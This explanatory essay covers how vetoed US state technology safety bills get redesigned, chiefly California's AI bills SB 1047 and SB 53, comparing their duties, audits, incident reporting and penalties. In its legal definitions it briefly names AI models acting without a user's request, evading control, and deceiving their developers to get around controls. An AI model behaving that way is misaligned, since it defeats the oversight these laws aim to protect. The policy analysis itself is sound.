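# How Vetoed Technology Safety Bills Are Redesigned

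## Vetoes, successor bills and the safety-relevant core

When a US state governor vetoes a technology safety bill, its author often returns a year or two later with a successor bill that has the same purpose and, in many cases, fewer demands. When the successor becomes law, some people think it is wiser than the original because its author took the objections seriously and dropped what would not have worked, while others think the author dropped the part that would have protected people. The best-known example is in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an artificial intelligence safety bill, in 2024 and signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, in 2025. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called SB 53 "largely a transparency law" and a small step, though one that later lawmakers could build on.

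### How a bill reaches the governor

Every state except Nebraska has two legislative chambers, and a bill must pass both. In California, committees of the first house examine a bill's policy and cost, and then the full house votes. The second house repeats these steps and typically amends the bill, so the first house must vote again on the changes (the "concurrence" vote in the California Budget & Policy Center's guide) before the bill goes to the governor.

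The governor then has a limited number of days to approve the bill, veto it or do nothing, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' account of that state's procedure. In California, a bill becomes law without a signature if the governor does nothing, according to a flowchart from the California State Assembly (2021). But in New York, inaction can kill a bill, which is called a pocket veto.

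A governor who vetoes a bill normally returns it with a veto message explaining the reasons. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) reproduces Newsom's messages in full. In a few paragraphs, he describes what the bill would do, states his objections and sometimes indicates what might change his mind. In 2024 he rejected a bill requiring newspapers to put their legal notices on a statewide website, because small papers would have to pay for the work, and he urged the Legislature to try again with that burden in mind. He also rejected minor changes to the state's Digital Infrastructure and Video Competition Act two years in a row because, he said, California needed larger ones. A veto therefore does not always push lawmakers toward a less demanding successor bill, though people usually expect it to.

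Newsom vetoed 931 of the 6,641 bills he considered from 2019 to 2025, or about 14%, according to *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (2025) by Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist who keeps statistics on the Legislature. Micheli also sorted the 2024 vetoes by stated reason, and CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom that covers state government, published the results. Newsom cited the budget for 30% and a policy disagreement for 27%. He called another 22% unnecessary, or an intrusion on the work of other agencies and local governments. These percentages cover only the reasons Newsom gave in his veto messages, which may not include all of his reasons.

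### Why legislatures rarely override

A legislature can override a veto and make the bill law. In California, this takes a two-thirds vote in each house (54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate) within 60 days. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), which lists vetoed bills returned to the chamber, gives the number of votes needed above each veto message.

Of the 189 bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024, 170 had passed both houses with more than two-thirds of the vote, apparently enough for an override, CalMatters found. Yet the Legislature last overrode the veto of a bill in July 1979, when it restored a measure by Assemblymember Lou Papan that restricted insurance sales by bank holding companies. Some accounts give 1980 instead. Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, explains that the Legislature did vote for an override in February 1980, but it restored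 only a single appropriation that the governor had struck out. By 2021 governors had issued 8,710 further vetoes, and the Legislature had overridden none of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021).

Political scientists who spoke to CalMatters offered two explanations. Dan Schnur said legislators fear retaliation, because a governor who has been overridden tends to veto more bills and to target the members who voted for the override. Thad Kousser suggested that legislators may be content to let the governor kill a bill they did not want to vote against. In 2024, Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill to license pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that process drug claims and negotiate prices between insurers and manufacturers. The bill had passed 70–0 and 38–2, and Wiener called the veto "deeply bad", but he did not ask for an override. He said he was considering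 whether to reintroduce the bill the next year.

California is an extreme case, but other legislatures also let vetoes stand. New York's Democrats held veto-proof majorities for three straight sessions without overriding a veto. As of June 2026, MultiState had counted nine states whose legislatures overrode at least one veto in the 2025–26 sessions. Kentucky's legislature overrode almost every veto, because a simple majority is enough there, and in Kansas a Republican supermajority overrode about two-thirds of a Democratic governor's vetoes. Colorado and California, the two states with the highest veto rates, were not among the nine. In both, one party held the governorship and both chambers, so the governors were vetoing bills their own party had passed.

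A legislator in Sacramento or Albany whose bill has been vetoed can therefore realistically either write one this governor will sign or wait for another governor. Many try the first. According to a CalMatters analysis carried by LAist, at least 80 of the more than 2,000 bills that California legislators introduced in 2025 resembled ones that Newsom or an earlier governor had vetoed. CalMatters also reported that Newsom vetoed six bills for the second time that year and described two of them as nearly identical to the earlier versions.

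### What a governor can do short of a veto

A good deal of redesign happens without any veto, and a count of vetoed bills misses it.

A veto threat can stop a bill without a veto. In 2024 Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, warned that he would veto a bill against bias in artificial intelligence, and it failed in the last days of the session, as Newsday (2024) reported. The next year's version passed the Senate, but another veto threat stopped it. In 2026 the bill's author, state senator James Maroney, reached a deal with Lamont. The Senate added the governor's proposals on young people's use of social media and chatbots, and the House passed the package 131–17, according to CT Mirror. Lamont never vetoed a version, so no veto message sets out his objections, and researchers have to infer them from press reports and the differences between the three texts.

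A governor can also sign a bill while asking for changes to it. Colorado's Jared Polis approved a broad artificial intelligence law in May 2024 "with reservations", Bloomberg Government (2024) reported, and asked industry and others to use the time before it took effect to "fine tune the provisions". Lawmakers later delayed the law. Newsom had a firmer commitment when he signed a 2024 bill on defective vehicles, because its authors had agreed to introduce an amending bill early in the next session that would let each carmaker choose whether to use the new procedures.

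New York routinely relies on that kind of promise. A chapter amendment is a change that the governor and the legislature agree on in exchange for the governor's signature, and then pass as a separate bill. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) gives a made-up case. The legislature cuts a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the change but wants to avoid the headlines a veto would bring, so she signs on the understanding that the legislature will raise the limit to $12,000 in a few months. Until then, the $2,000 limit is law. Nothing legally binds either side, though Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, knew of no case in which the deal had broken down.

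Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that New York Governor Kathy Hochul had amended roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate, and vetoed about one in eight. State senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal told them that an amended law is better than a veto if it advances the issue, because a sponsor can come back later for the rest. Advocates disagreed, saying that once part of a bill is law, few people have the enthusiasm to pass the missing part.

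New York's artificial intelligence safety law, the RAISE Act, took this route. Hochul opened the negotiation in 2025 with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, and legislators won back a handful of stronger provisions, according to City & State New York (2025). She signed the original bill in December 2025. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) noted that some safety advocates said the agreed changes had considerably weakened it. The amendments became law on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. In a case like this, the fair comparison is between the text the legislature first passed and the text now in force, even though the governor never vetoed the bill.

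Some state constitutions formalize bargaining between governors and legislatures through the amendatory veto, which lets a governor return a bill with the changes they want. About 30% of governors have this power, according to *Chapter 14* of an American government textbook.

### Three ways to write a safety law

What a successor bill loses depends heavily on the kind of law first proposed. For example, a company might sell a wall heater that learns when people are at home and switches itself on. After a few of the heaters overheat, a legislator wants to act.

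A transparency-only law makes firms publish or report what they do about safety without prescribing what they must do. Under such a law, a heater maker would have to post its plan for preventing fires and tell a state office about any fires. If the plan is to test one heater in ten thousand and the company does so, it has obeyed the law. The state can fine it for failing to disclose or for lying. Any improvement in the heaters has to come from people who read the plan, such as buyers, insurers, reporters and legislators, or from the company's wish to avoid publishing an embarrassing plan.

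The liability approach makes a firm pay for harm it causes. The state need not inspect a product such as a heater before it goes on sale. If the heater burns down a house, the attorney general can sue, and so can the family if the statute contains a private right of action, which lets injured people sue as well as the state. Ordinary law already allows many negligence suits, so a liability bill is useful for what it adds, such as a clearer duty, a lighter burden of proof or a larger penalty. The company takes care because it expects to pay for harm, but that incentive weakens if families can seldom prove what started the fire or if the company would go bankrupt before paying.

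Under the licensing approach, a firm needs approval from the state, or from a body the state recognises, before it may build, release or keep running a product. The heater maker would submit its design and test results and wait for a decision. The agency could demand an automatic cut-off, refuse the application, or later withdraw its approval, which would take the heater off the market. This process takes time, and the agency needs staff who understand heaters at least as well as the company does.

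Legislatures use liability, licensing and publication requirements, often in combination. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that holds companies liable if they fail to protect a child from harm, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026). Wiener's pharmacy bill was a licensing bill. SB 53 relies mostly on publication requirements, but it also protects employees who report dangers.

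### The safety-relevant core

A bill's safety-relevant core consists of the parts that would themselves reduce the harm it targets. Bills also contain a lot of other material. The Connecticut law of 2026, for example, requires chatbot operators to make reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal thoughts and to have a protocol for responding. It also promotes a state academy for artificial intelligence skills, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). The academy may be a good idea, but the law would protect chatbot users just as well without it. Five questions help identify the core.

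- Duty: must the firm take precautions?
- Information: does anyone outside learn what it does?
- Independent check: does anyone independent verify it?
- Power to stop: can anyone halt the product?
- Consequence: what follows if the firm fails?

For the heater, a pure example of each approach would give these answers.

| | Transparency-only | Liability | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Only to publish and report | Reasonable care, which a court judges after a fire | Meet the agency's standard before sale |
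| Information | Public plan and fire reports | Whatever a lawsuit brings out | The agency sees the tests; the public may not |
| Independent check | None | A court, after the harm | The agency or a recognised laboratory |
| Power to stop | None | Occasionally, by court order | Refusal or withdrawal of approval |
| Consequence | A fine for silence or falsehood | Damages | Loss of the right to sell |

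A yes or no alone can mislead. New York's LLC Transparency Act, which was meant to identify the owners of limited liability companies, originally called for a public database. Chapter amendment negotiations limited access to law enforcement and regulators. Under both versions, someone outside the company learns who owns it, so the answer to the information question is yes each time. But Reinvent Albany said that Hochul had removed the heart of the bill, while Hoylman-Sigal, its sponsor, thought that what survived would bring serious public benefits. It matters who receives the information and what they can do with it. The consequence question needs the same care, because a fine for a missing report differs from compensation for a burned house.

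The five questions are a provisional yardstick. Licensing fills every row of the table, but an agency can still approve a bad heater, or delay a good one while people go on using something worse. The main positions on safety legislation weight the questions differently. People who favour disclosure first care most about information, because they think a state should find out what firms do before telling them what to do. Supporters of liability emphasise the consequence, and expect that a firm that will have to pay for harm will choose sensible precautions itself. Supporters of licensing put the independent check and the power to stop first, because compensation cannot repair some harms. Opponents of state mandates would object to the scoring itself, because it counts protections but not their cost, including the cost of fifty states each writing its own rules.

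### Three meanings of "learning"

Defenders of a successor bill often say that its authors learned from the veto. "Learned" can mean three different things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Legislators can learn more about the problem, such as how often heaters catch fire and why. When Newsom vetoed the pharmacy licensing bill, he wrote that the state needed more data. Susan Bonilla, who led the pharmacists' association that sponsored the bill, replied that a 2020 study had already supplied the data and that the bill contained the study's recommendations.

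Legislators can learn which tools work, such as whether published plans, lawsuits or inspections prevent fires. This knowledge mostly comes from laws in operation. California gave local prosecutors power to enforce parts of its labour code only until 2029, and Newsom wrote that the period would allow the state to judge how well local enforcement worked. A vetoed bill never takes effect, so it provides no evidence of whether its provisions would have worked. Legislators who drop a provision because it does not work need evidence from elsewhere, such as another state or an older industry.

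Legislators can also learn what the governor will sign. Assemblymember Ash Kalra spent seven years on a bill to stop foreign labour contractors from exploiting workers, and Newsom signed it in 2025 after Kalra narrowed it to farmworkers to meet the governor's concerns. The change shows what Newsom would accept, but not that other foreign workers needed the protection any less. Changes made to win a signature can add safeguards as well as remove them. Newsom vetoed a bill on cannabis cafés in 2023, citing the health of their staff, and signed a similar one in 2024 after its author added guidance on second-hand smoke and a right for staff to wear respirators at the employer's expense.

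A vetoed bill can also return without anyone having learned anything from the veto. In 2026 California lawmakers sent Newsom a measure on disclosure of data centres' water use that was nearly identical to one he had vetoed the year before. La (2026) reported in *Newsom shot down these proposals. They're back on his desk* that the change in between was in public opinion, which had turned further against data centres.

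## California's SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

Wiener's artificial intelligence bill, unlike the data centre measure, went back to Newsom without most of its requirements. SB 1047 would have required the companies that train the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and to hire outside auditors to check that they did. SB 53 requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish.

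### SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly vote fell six short of the 54 needed to override a veto, so the bill lacked the veto-proof majority that most bills vetoed that year had.

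The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of "covered models", defined as those whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model took on a developer's duties only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the operation counts every year by regulation. It could not change the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

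SB 1047 targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if its actions would be a serious crime when committed by a person, and other harms of comparable severity. The bill set no number for "mass casualties" and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

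Several duties applied before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated hackers. It had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its protections and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protections, if they worked, had to satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of carrying it out, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

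SB 1047 required a developer to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer made this judgement without needing official approval, but the attorney general could challenge it in court afterwards. The bill listed what a court should weigh in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, including how its plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

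From January 1, 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the bill's duties. The auditor could have seen unredacted material, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the report. A senior executive would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general, with an assessment of the risk that the safety plan would prove insufficient.

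SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its outputs) would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. A model that started acting without a user's request would have counted under the same condition.

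The bill also put duties on companies that rent out clusters of linked machines theoretically capable of 10^20 operations a second. A customer using a whole cluster at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The operator had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, record how they paid, assess whether they meant to train one, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the customer's machines down.

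A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. Its members would have included experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, one person from the AI industry, and one from the open-source community, which shares models for anyone to use and modify. The board would have had no role in approving individual models.

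SB 1047's whistleblower protections were broad. They covered employees, company officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. These people could report to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law, or that any AI model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

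Under SB 1047, the attorney general could sue for civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, as well as for injunctions, damages and punitive damages. The bill voided contract terms that shifted liability onto customers and required courts to disregard corporate structures set up to avoid liability. It gave people injured by a model no new right to sue, but did not change their rights under existing law.

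### What earlier drafts had already lost

SB 1047 was stronger in June 2024 than when the legislature passed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that month, describes a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, that would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, accredited auditors and charged fees to cover its costs. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. That requirement came close to licensing, although the analysis states that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime". Under the version that passed, the auditor would have reported once a year, and no release would have depended on the result.

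The June draft also let the attorney general ask a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights, if there was harm or an imminent threat. Its civil penalties were the same 10% and 30%, but of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The state did not have to show that anyone had been harmed to seek these penalties.

Wiener removed much of this on August 15. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. It says the Frontier Model Division was cut because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead", and its most important tasks went to the Government Operations Agency. Civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat. Executives no longer had to sign their certifications under penalty of perjury. The bill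 stopped naming shutdown and deletion as remedies. A court could still have granted an injunction, but it would have had to rely on ordinary law to order either one. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Reasonable care is the usual standard in injury lawsuits and allows for harms that a careful company could not foresee.

A few of the August changes made the bill stricter. Earlier versions would have required developers to send their safety plans and audit reports only to the state, while the amended bill would have also required them to publish redacted versions. Rules for auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings would have faced fines. The annual audit would also have started two years earlier than the certificate in the June version.

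### The veto message

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he first wrote that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, then made two main objections to the bill.

One of Governor Gavin Newsom's objections to SB 1047 was that it covered models based on their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

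Newsom's other objection was about evidence. He wrote that he could not accept a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, and to his own agencies' study of threats to California's critical infrastructure.

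Newsom conceded a good deal to Wiener. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

In his veto message, Newsom did not specifically criticise the shutdown requirement, the audits, the 72-hour reports, the whistleblower rules or the size of the penalties. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models and the duties on computing providers only while summarising the bill. His complaint about strict standards for basic functions applies indirectly to all of the duties, since it concerns how widely they applied. Still, someone rewriting SB 1047 from the message alone would have changed its scope and evidence base first, and would have had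 little reason to cut the audits.

### How SB 53 changed between July and September 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was still modest then. Its subject line covered only whistleblowers, foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 1047 had also proposed. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0. On July 9, Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor, announced that Wiener was expanding it to carry out the experts' recommendations.

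The expanded text of SB 53 required the largest developers to publish safety protocols and a report on each new model, and to notify the attorney general of serious incidents within 15 days. It also let the attorney general redefine, by regulation, which companies the law covered. Wiener ended one social media post about the bill with "No liability". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* treated this as the main difference from SB 1047, because a developer would no longer be liable under the bill for releasing a model that caused critical harm.

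The bill then became stricter for a few weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes amendments Wiener had accepted. Developers would have to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The auditors would check whether a company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine compliance. A company would have to report the first time one of its models crossed a danger threshold the company had set. It would also have to disclose whether it could promptly shut down the copies it controlled, though according to the analysis it would not need to have that ability. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee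 approved the bill with these additions over the industry's renewed objections.

The July amendments also set tiered penalties. An unknowing violation that put nobody at risk could cost up to $10,000, but a first offender could avoid the penalty by correcting the violation within 30 days. A violation that was either knowing or dangerous could cost up to $100,000. One that was both could cost up to $1 million the first time and $10 million after that.

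Amendments on September 5, a week before the final votes, removed most of these additions. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for September 11, lists the cuts, which committee staff said were meant to address opponents' concerns. The amendments dropped the audit requirement, raised the company revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers and auditors. Companies would send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, rather than publish the assessments.

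The attorney general lost the power to make rules. According to a transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener told a hearing that the Department of Technology would instead write an annual report "recommending changes to the Legislature". MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* called this a notable change. If training methods improve so much that a dangerous model needs less than 10^26 operations, the Legislature now has to pass another bill, and the governor has to sign it, to cover that model.

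The final text of SB 53 also drops or weakens other provisions of the July text, changes that the committee's list mentions only in general terms or not at all. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut their models down. The July text required them only to disclose whether they could, and the final text drops even that. It also drops the duty to report when a model first crosses a danger threshold. Theft of a model's weights, which counted as an incident in itself in the July text, now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

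The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. But the new cap applies to every kind of violation, so the most the state can claim for a late document rose from $10,000 to $1 million. The 30-day chance to correct a first minor mistake also disappeared. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and remained opposed unless Wiener made more amendments.

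The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The governor's office praised SB 53's "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

### SB 53 as signed

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and sets no threshold for computing cost. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers,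 defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten matters, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, what it does if they could, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight. The law sets no standard that the company's approach to any of these matters must meet. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

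SB 53 defines "catastrophic" risk more narrowly than SB 1047 defined critical harm. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and losses in share value.

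Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model. For a smaller developer, this contains little more than a contact method, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and its intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

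SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident the law lists require that harm has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report incidents. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that does not name companies.

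The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees.

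Only large developers face SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies if they fail to publish or send a required document, make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fail to report an incident or fail to follow their own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not cover its failure to do so.

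### Provision by provision

The table marks each SB 1047 provision as kept, weakened or dropped in SB 53, and each provision that SB 53 added as new.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, no cost test | Kept |
| Company-size test | None | Main duties start above $500 million in revenue | New |
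| Updating the scope | By regulation, with the board's approval | Department of Technology advises the Legislature | Weakened |
| Harms covered | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and comparable harms | Over 50 casualties or over $1 billion of damage, from listed causes | Weakened |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Kept |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | None | Dropped |
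| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | None | Dropped |
| Cybersecurity | Reasonable protections before training | Company describes its practices | Weakened |
| Shutdown capability | Required | None | Dropped |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | None; company summarises any outside evaluators' role | Dropped |
| Executive's signed statement | Every year | None | Dropped |
| Public report on each new model | None | Yes | New |
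| Reports on risks from internal use | None | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly | New |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including near misses | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; mostly after harm | Weakened |
| Duties on computing providers | Customer checks and shutdown ability | None | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Nine members | None | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, officers, and contractors and advisers on critical risks | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Weakened |
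| Anonymous internal channel | Yes | Yes, at large developers | Kept |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of compute cost | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Attorney general's damages and injunctions | Yes | None in the act | Dropped |
| CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster, if funded | Plan for a public cluster, if funded | Kept |
| City and county rules | No provision | Overrides those on the same risk from 2025 onwards | New |
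| Federal substitute for incident reports | No provision | State may accept an equivalent | New |

Of the 18 SB 1047 provisions in the table, four survived more or less whole, six survived in a weaker form and eight were dropped. The provisions vary greatly in importance, so the count is a rough guide.

Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it selected models by size instead of danger. SB 53 uses the same count of operations and adds a test of company revenue, which moves it further from what he asked for. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies pointed this out in September 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". SB 53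 does more to meet Newsom's request for evidence, because incident reports and risk summaries will give the state information it did not have in 2024.

### The five questions

SB 1047 would have required companies to take reasonable care, so a company could have broken the law even while following its own safety plan if the plan was too weak. SB 53 instead requires a company to keep the promises in the plan it writes, and the state can penalise it for skipping a test it said it would run. The company can weaken those promises as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days, and the penalty for breaking one gives it some motive to promise less. The findings at the start of SB 53 say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no later section requires them to do so.

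SB 53 compares best with SB 1047 on the information companies must disclose. The public gets a report with every new model, which SB 1047 did not require, and the state gets regular updates on risks inside the companies before they release anything. However, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request the unredacted safety plan and audit report at any time. SB 53 requires companies to explain their redactions and keep the full text for five years, but it gives no official a right to read it.

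SB 1047 would have required an annual independent audit, but SB 53 does not. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties and summarise how far they took part in assessing each model, but it could comply by reporting that they took no part. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded after the audit requirement was dropped that enforcement was now more "trust" than "verify", because it depended on whistleblowers and incident reports.

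SB 1047 would have given the government less power to stop a model than its reputation suggests. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to state when they would do so, and computing providers to be able to cut off customers. But the government would have needed a court injunction to force a shutdown, and Wiener had already deleted the words that named shutdown as a remedy. SB 53 requires none of these abilities and does not authorise the attorney general to seek an injunction, though the attorney general might still seek one under other California law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

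### The penalty for a $100 million model

The consequences are easiest to compare for a hypothetical model whose training compute cost just over $100 million and whose developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue. That compute cost is about the minimum that would have brought the model under SB 1047, and that revenue is high enough for SB 53's penalties to apply.

For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, SB 1047 would have capped civil penalties at $10 million for a first violation (10% of the compute cost) and $30 million for a later one (30%). SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, whatever the compute cost. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, SB 1047's caps would have been $100 million and $300 million, while SB 53's would still be $1 million. Since a large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue by definition, one maximum penalty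 under SB 53 is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

SB 1047 would have allowed its percentage penalties only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 allows penalties even when a violation causes no harm.

| What the developer does | Maximum under SB 1047 | Maximum under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
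| Publishes its safety plan late, and nobody is at risk | $0 | $1 million |
| Skips tests that its plan promises, and no harm or imminent threat follows | $0 | $1 million |
| Skips the tests, and the model then causes injuries as a result | $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 has the larger penalty for the first two kinds of failure, which are also the ones the state can catch before anyone is harmed. SB 1047's final text had no fine for them, because Wiener had removed it in August 2024, though the bill would have let the attorney general ask a court to order the company to comply. Violations can add up under SB 53, but a company would need more than ten at the full amount to exceed SB 1047's cap for one first offence.

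The last row understates the difference, because SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general claim damages. If an attack on a power grid caused $600 million in losses and the developer's lack of care helped cause it, the state could have sued for those losses on top of the $10 million. Under SB 53, it could claim up to $1 million for each promise in the framework that the company broke. If nobody was killed or injured, the company might not even have to report the attack, because $600 million is below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

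## The case for disclosure first

People who favour disclosure first can admit that SB 53 would let a $600 million attack go unreported and still think it was the right kind of law for California to start with. They argue that regulators do not yet know enough about frontier models to tell companies how to make them safe. They think the first law should therefore make companies produce evidence, hold them to promises they have already made, and protect employees who speak up. Stricter rules can follow once officials know what to require.

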